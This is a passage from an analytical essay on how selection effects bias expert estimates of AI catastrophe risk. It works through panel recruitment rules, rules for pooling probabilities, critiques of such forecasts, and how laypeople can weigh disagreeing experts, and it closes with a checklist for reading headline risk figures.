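The institute's written summary gives the catastrophe medians for experts as a single group and doesn't separate out superforecasters, economists or policy specialists. Separate figures would test for selection better than the forecasts of AI progress do. If economists and computer scientists put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and policy specialists put it at 15%, the policy specialists' reasons for entering the field would be worth examining. Similar figures from all four groups would make selection by profession a less likely explanation for the panel's estimates, though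 differences between those who agreed to join and those who declined could still affect every group.

### A panel of people who study harm

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland recruited 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* in late 2025. They defined experts as people with substantial knowledge or experience of "identifying, assessing, or addressing harms associated with artificial intelligence". A candidate needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

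This definition makes sense for a study that compares 24 kinds of harm, but it rules out a neutral pool. It might exclude an engineer who has spent a decade improving AI and never written about its dangers, or someone who studied those dangers briefly, decided they were minor and moved on.

The researchers recruited people through direct invitations, recommendations from participants, professional networks and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people they contacted through invitations or recommendations, 163 completed the survey. The other respondents, about 109 of the 272 (40%), must have come through the networks or the form. The researchers acknowledge that experts who nominate themselves may be more concerned about AI than other experts.

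Participants then rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, and between 34 and 163 people rated each one. A specialist in AI-designed weapons would rate those weapons but could skip job losses, and a labour economist could do the reverse. The panel already consisted of people who study harm, and each estimate may therefore come from the members most worried about that particular risk. The researchers also mention this possibility.

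The panel's estimates were high. Assuming no new safeguards, it put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 21% from weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, both figures fell to 12%. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy or privacy.

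The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was less worried than the 272 experts. Its experts gave at most a one-in-four chance that, by 2031, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The 272 experts gave similar figures for single categories of risk, but their threshold was a million deaths, with about the same financial damage. Since an event that kills 50 people is much more likely than one that kills a million, one would expect the institute's panel to give a much higher figure.

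Selection for concern could explain this, but so could differences between the questions. The 272 experts could count the collapse of democratic institutions as a catastrophic outcome even if nobody died. The study also reports averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the institute reports medians.

The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The researchers did this three times. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and reading other people's reasons can clear up misunderstandings about a question. But participants don't see the reasons of sceptics who never joined. If most participants start out worried, more rounds may increase agreement without making the answers more accurate.

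Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but, according to the researchers, had no influence on the data or analysis. The trade publication IDM, in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, reports that two of the 272 panelists were bank employees. Two people could hardly change the averages for most risks, so how the other 270 joined the panel matters far more.

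### Official panels

Governments have tried to keep their advice on AI independent mainly by restricting advisers' jobs and financial interests. The European Union's AI Act, for example, provides for a scientific panel to help enforce its rules on the most capable AI models. Article 68 requires the panel's members to have scientific or technical expertise and to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose AI models. They must also act impartially and publicly declare their interests.

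Two professors with opposite views could both pass this test. One might have warned for ten years that AI may kill everyone, while the other spent just as long calling that idea science fiction. If neither has ever taken money from an AI company, both are independent of the industry, but each has a reputation to defend and strong beliefs that long predate the appointment. An engineer at an AI company would fail the test even with no fixed opinion about catastrophe.

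Excluding company employees could tilt a panel towards concern if people who expect AI to go well tend to take jobs in industry. The 2023 AI Impacts survey suggests that any such effect is small for AI researchers in general, because those in industry and academia gave the same median estimate.

The United Nations has a broader rule for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. After an open call, the Secretary-General recommends 40 candidates for the Assembly to appoint, and they serve in a personal capacity. Members are chosen for expertise and for a balance of disciplines, regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

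These rules prevent a single country or company from dominating the panel, but its members could still hold similar beliefs about AI risk. Forty people from forty countries might have read the same books and attended the same conferences. An open call also attracts people who already consider the subject important, as the self-nomination form did in the study of 272 experts. Believing that AI is dangerous or harmless is not normally a conflict of interest, so members have no obvious duty to disclose that belief.

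About thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. A government can choose someone who shares its view of AI, whether it wants to attract AI companies or regulate them. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had called for a pause in AI development before he took the job, though his appointment broke no rule about independence. The report has many other contributors, and it describes disagreements among experts instead of polling its advisers for a probability of catastrophe.

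Any of these bodies could ask candidates what they believe before appointing them, but to balance a panel it would first have to decide how many worried and unworried members to include. Equal numbers would make little sense if nearly all informed people considered the danger negligible, or if nearly all considered it serious. The right proportions depend on what well-informed people believe when nobody has selected them for their beliefs, and the body does not have that information.

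## What can be done with estimates from selected groups

A reader who cannot find a neutral pool may average the biased ones, but the result depends heavily on which groups the reader includes and how the reader combines them. For example, three groups with medians of 25%, 5% and 0.4% have a mean of about 10% and a median of 5%. Without the lowest group, the mean is 15%. These figures are close to the published medians for safety leaders, AI researchers and superforecasters, but those groups answered different questions, so the example illustrates only the arithmetic.

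### Pooling rules

A pooling rule is a formula for turning several estimates into one. The most familiar is the arithmetic mean, which here is

(25% + 5% + 0.4%) / 3 ≈ 10%.

Another is the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the cube root:

∛(0.333 × 0.0526 × 0.00402) ≈ 0.041,

which is a probability of about 4%. Averaging the three log-odds gives the same result. The median is 5%.

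Weighting the groups by headcount gives an estimate close to that of the largest survey. The published figures come from 59 safety leaders, 1,321 conference authors and 88 superforecasters, so conference authors make up 90% of the people. The weighted arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the weighted geometric mean of odds is 4.6%, both close to the conference authors' own 5%. Conference authors outnumber the other groups because AI Impacts emailed thousands of them, which is unrelated to how much each of them knows about catastrophe.

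Changing the list of groups makes even more difference than changing the rule:

| Groups in the pool | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| Without the 25% group | 2.7% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Without the 0.4% group | 15% | 12% | 15% |
| All three, with the 25% group counted as two | 14% | 6.5% | 15% |

In the last row, the analyst has counted safety researchers at companies and at non-profits as separate groups with the same median. This triples the overall median, although the answers are unchanged.

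No rule for pooling estimates is correct in every situation. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out the conditions under which each common rule gives the right probability. The arithmetic mean is right when exactly one of several alternatives applies, so it suits a reader who thinks that one group has the correct figure but doesn't know which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who has heard 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know whom to trust. The arithmetic mean of those two estimates is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

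The two means differ most in how they handle very low estimates. If the lowest group in the example said 0.04% instead of 0.4%, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 10%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 4% to 1.9%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this sensitivity as an advantage of the geometric method, because an expert who gives a tiny probability may have good evidence for it. The sensitivity is less of an advantage if the expert is overconfident.

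If the groups had independent evidence and the same prior probability, the right method would be to multiply the strengths of their evidence. Extending the formula of Tammet and colleagues to three groups gives 41% with a shared prior of 1%, but only 2.5% with a shared prior of 5%. With the 1% prior, the groups at 25% and 5% have both found evidence of danger, and the two findings reinforce each other. This rule fits AI risk poorly because the groups have read many of the same papers.

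Tammet and colleagues also cite studies in which researchers improved scores in forecasting tournaments by multiplying the average log-odds by a number greater than one, which moves the pooled estimate further from 50%. Doubling the average log-odds in the example would reduce the pooled estimate from 4% to 0.17%. Tournament organisers can find the best multiplier by testing it against outcomes, but no such outcomes exist for human extinction.

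How much this matters depends on the decision. A government that would act on any risk above 1% would act whichever of the three simple rules it used, but one that would act only above 6% would act only if it used the arithmetic mean.

### When opposite biases cancel

It is tempting to think that a group selected for concern and a group selected for optimism will balance each other. Suppose that selection raises one group's log-odds by a and lowers the other's by b. If the analyst averages log-odds, giving the concerned group weight w and the optimistic group weight 1 − w, the remaining bias is

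wa − (1 − w)b.

Averaging the log-odds of fields with opposite selection biases removes the bias only if the weights happen to make the biases cancel. In the entry model, selection raised one field's log-odds by 2.25 and lowered another's by 1.125, which moved their medians from 3% to 23% and 1%. Averaging the log-odds with equal weights gives 5%, and the arithmetic mean of the two medians gives 12%. Recovering 3% requires a weight of exactly one-third on the more concerned field's log-odds.

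To find that weight, an analyst must know a and b, or at least their ratio. An analyst who knew both could correct each group directly and would not need cancellation.

### Setting the numbers aside

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They write that a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic needs past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, from which they can extrapolate to the rare large ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither similar past cases nor a theory of that kind.

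Track records are little help in judging estimates of tiny risks, because a forecaster can greatly exaggerate those risks and still score well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Showing reliably which of them was better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and about a trillion with the Brier score.

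Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see the spread of answers as a sign that forecasters are guessing. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. If these figures must be used, Narayanan and Kapoor would give more weight to the superforecasters, citing research in which trained forecasters beat domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that the tournament's superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on near-term questions, which weakens that advice.

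Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also about legitimacy. Restricting the release of open AI models, for example, would harm people and companies that benefit from them. In their view, a government owes those people a justification that they could not reasonably reject, and a guess does not provide one.

But a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide what to do, and its decision can imply a view of the probability. Suppose that a safety measure costs $50 billion and would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one-hundredth of its current level. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people and the government values each life at $1 million, the measure is worth its cost when the probability is above

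$50 billion / (0.01 × $800 trillion) ≈ 0.6%.

A government that accepted these values but rejected the measure would be acting as if the risk were below 0.6%. Its decision would be consistent with the group's estimate of 0.4% but not with the other groups' estimates of 5% and 25%, whether or not it had read them.

This reply has limits, because a government might reject the measure if it doubts that the measure would work or thinks it has no right to impose the burden, and neither reason implies a low probability. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust this kind of calculation, because when billions of lives are at stake, even a small and uncheckable probability can justify drastic measures. They recommend policies that fit a range of risk estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. A reader of their essay asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high,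 and pointed out that the same uncertainty undermines the essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger.

Governments can make some progress with policies that work well whichever estimates are right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which discusses when AGI will arrive, compares such policies to military planning, in which officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. It also recommends asking forecasters how a particular policy would change the outcome, because a probability alone doesn't show whether acting would help. Some choices remain difficult, such as when a regulator must either stop a company from training a more powerful system or let it go ahead.

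### Discounting each group

Anyone who uses the figures as published is assuming that selection had no effect, which is hard to believe of a group like the summit attendees. The obvious alternative is to estimate the effect and subtract it. In the entry model, selection shifts a group's log-odds by kσ², where k is the strength of selection and σ the spread of opinion, so

corrected log-odds = reported log-odds − kσ².

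Tammet and colleagues derive an exact correction for a different distortion, in which every source exaggerates its log-odds by the same factor. Their correction also works only if the analyst knows the size of the distortion, and k is unknown.

Readers therefore have to supply their own k, and they can easily choose one that supports what they already believe. Suppose a worried reader and a sceptical reader both accept the three medians, use the geometric mean of odds, and assume a spread of 1.35, the value implied by the summit survey:

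| Group | Reported median | Worried reader's k | Corrected median | Sceptical reader's k | Corrected median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders | 25% | 0 | 25% | 1 | 5% |
| AI researchers | 5% | −0.5 | 12% | 0.5 | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | −0.5 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.16% |
| Pooled estimate | 4% | | 7% | | 1.2% |

The worried reader thinks that safety leaders are concerned because of what they have learned, that people go into AI research because they expect it to do good, and that the most worried forecasters have left to work on safety. The sceptical reader can use two arguments from Narayanan and Kapoor. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, a belief that can also reasonably lead them to fear it. The forecasting and effective altruism communities overlap, so people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. All these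 reasons are plausible, but they lead to final estimates that differ almost sixfold.

Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters may overestimate the risk and set aside the reasons why they may underestimate it. They say that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible rule for choosing policies, but it doesn't show that selection raises estimates more than it lowers them.

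Readers can limit their own influence on the result by choosing k before they see a group's estimate and by reporting results for a range of values. Choosing a k just large enough to remove the whole gap between a group and everyone else would discard whatever the group has learned.

### Judging arguments instead of people

A reader could instead ignore who believes what and examine the reasons, but many of the reasons are technical. In *Experts*, a philosophy paper on how laypeople can choose between experts who disagree, Goldman (2001) calls a statement "esoteric" if only specialists can tell whether it is true and "exoteric" if outsiders can check it too. The claim that a training method will still work on a far more capable AI system is esoteric, while the claim that the law requires companies to test their systems before release is exoteric.

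Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that laypeople can use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. A layperson who can't follow an argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. That didn't happen in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, where each side could list the other's best arguments and neither changed its mind much.

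Experts' interests can strongly affect their conclusions. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. With AI, both safety researchers and builders have something to lose by changing their minds, so looking at their interests does less to distinguish between them.

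Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess now may become one that anyone can check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. The same kind of check works for predictions about what AI will be able to do next year, but not for predictions of extinction.

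Agreement is less useful than it looks. Suppose that experts A and B both believe that AI is very dangerous. By Bayes' rule, their shared belief should multiply a layperson's odds by

If two people, A and B, both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio for that claim given both their beliefs is [P(A believes it | true) / P(A believes it | false)] × [P(B believes it | A does, true) / P(B believes it | A does, false)].

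If A is three times as likely to believe in the danger when it is real as when it is not, the first ratio is 3, and a layperson who started at 3% should move to 8.5%. If B investigated independently and is equally reliable, the second ratio is also 3, and the layperson should move to 22%. But if B is just as likely to follow A when A is wrong as when A is right, the second ratio is 1, and the layperson should stay at 8.5%, even if a hundred more people follow A in the same way.

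Selection can have the same effect as imitation, because a group that admits only believers will agree whether or not the danger is real. The number of people who qualify could still be informative, but only if the layperson also knew how many people had considered the arguments and rejected them. Weighting groups by headcount ignores this problem, and Goldman points out that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger one.

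Experts can count as independent without working in isolation. Someone who hears an expert's reasons, looks hard for objections and finds no good ones adds evidence, because they might have caught a mistake. By this standard, Hinton's alarm is stronger evidence to an outsider than the alarm of another recruit who joined AI safety after reading the usual books.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's tests pick out good experts but argues that laypeople cannot apply them reliably. Scientists constantly depend on each other, as when a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and it takes expertise in a field to tell sensible trust from groupthink. A well-prepared debater can also look better than a real expert. Levy thinks people mostly use such tests to extend trust they already have, for instance by respecting credentials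 from institutions they like. The two readers who chose different values of k did something similar.

Levy's objection is convincing if a layperson hopes to use the tests to decide whether safety researchers or their critics are right. It has less force against modest uses that require no technical knowledge, such as noticing that a survey question never mentions AI or that all the experts in an article work for the same organisation.

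### Collecting better data

Researchers could reduce the guesswork by measuring selection. A study that followed computer science students from their first year could estimate k by comparing those who later went into AI safety or joined an AI company with those who did not. If opinions have the spread of 1.5 used in the entry model, 30 entrants would be enough to measure k to within about 0.24. If one student in 200 goes into AI safety, the study would need about 6,000 students. Paying each student $20 for the first survey would cost $120,000, about a third of the $345,000 grant for one AI Impacts survey.

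The main drawback is that the results would take five or ten years. They would also describe the next generation of experts, who may have joined the field for different reasons than today's leaders did.

Surveys could improve sooner, by paying a smaller random sample more so that a larger share responds. Suppose researchers pick 500 conference authors at random and 80% respond. If 40% of respondents are concerned, the share among all 500 must be between 32% and 52%. If only 15% responded and the same 40% of them were concerned, the range would be 6% to 91%. Paying 400 respondents $500 each would cost $200,000, compared with about $140,000 for the 2023 AI Impacts survey if all 2,778 respondents took their $50.

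More money may not be enough to get such a high response rate, since few of the experts on the mixed panel's lists joined even for $2,000 a year. It would make sense to test several payments on small random groups first.

Every organisation that publishes an estimate could also publish its entry rules, who chose the invitees, how many declined, and how many answered without giving a number. The mixed panel's report shows how useful this can be by comparing the people invited with those who took part. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasting bodies be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that they include econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. Few people in those fields chose their profession because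 of their views on AI.

Finally, fellowships and AI companies could keep in touch with people who leave by asking newcomers to agree to a short annual survey that continues after they change jobs. An outside body should keep the answers so that employers cannot see who is worried. Comparing the last estimates people gave before leaving with those of colleagues who stayed would show how strongly beliefs about risk affect whether people leave. Former members have little reason to reply, so this survey would need to pay well too.

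### A checklist for headline figures

- Find the exact question. Check whether it concerns extinction, loss of control or a smaller disaster, whether AI has to be the cause, and by what date.
- Find out who chose the people asked, and whether someone with the opposite opinion would have been likely to join that group.
- Look for the number invited as well as the number who answered, and for how many declined to give a probability.
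- Check whether the figure is a mean or a median, which groups went into it, and how much it changes if one of them is left out.
- Ask whether the experts reached their views separately or learned them from the same few people.
- Look for the opinions of people who studied the subject and left.
- Before discounting a group for bias, apply the same discount to a group you agree with.
- Work out what probability would change the decision at hand. If every plausible estimate is on the same side of it, the disagreement doesn't affect that decision.
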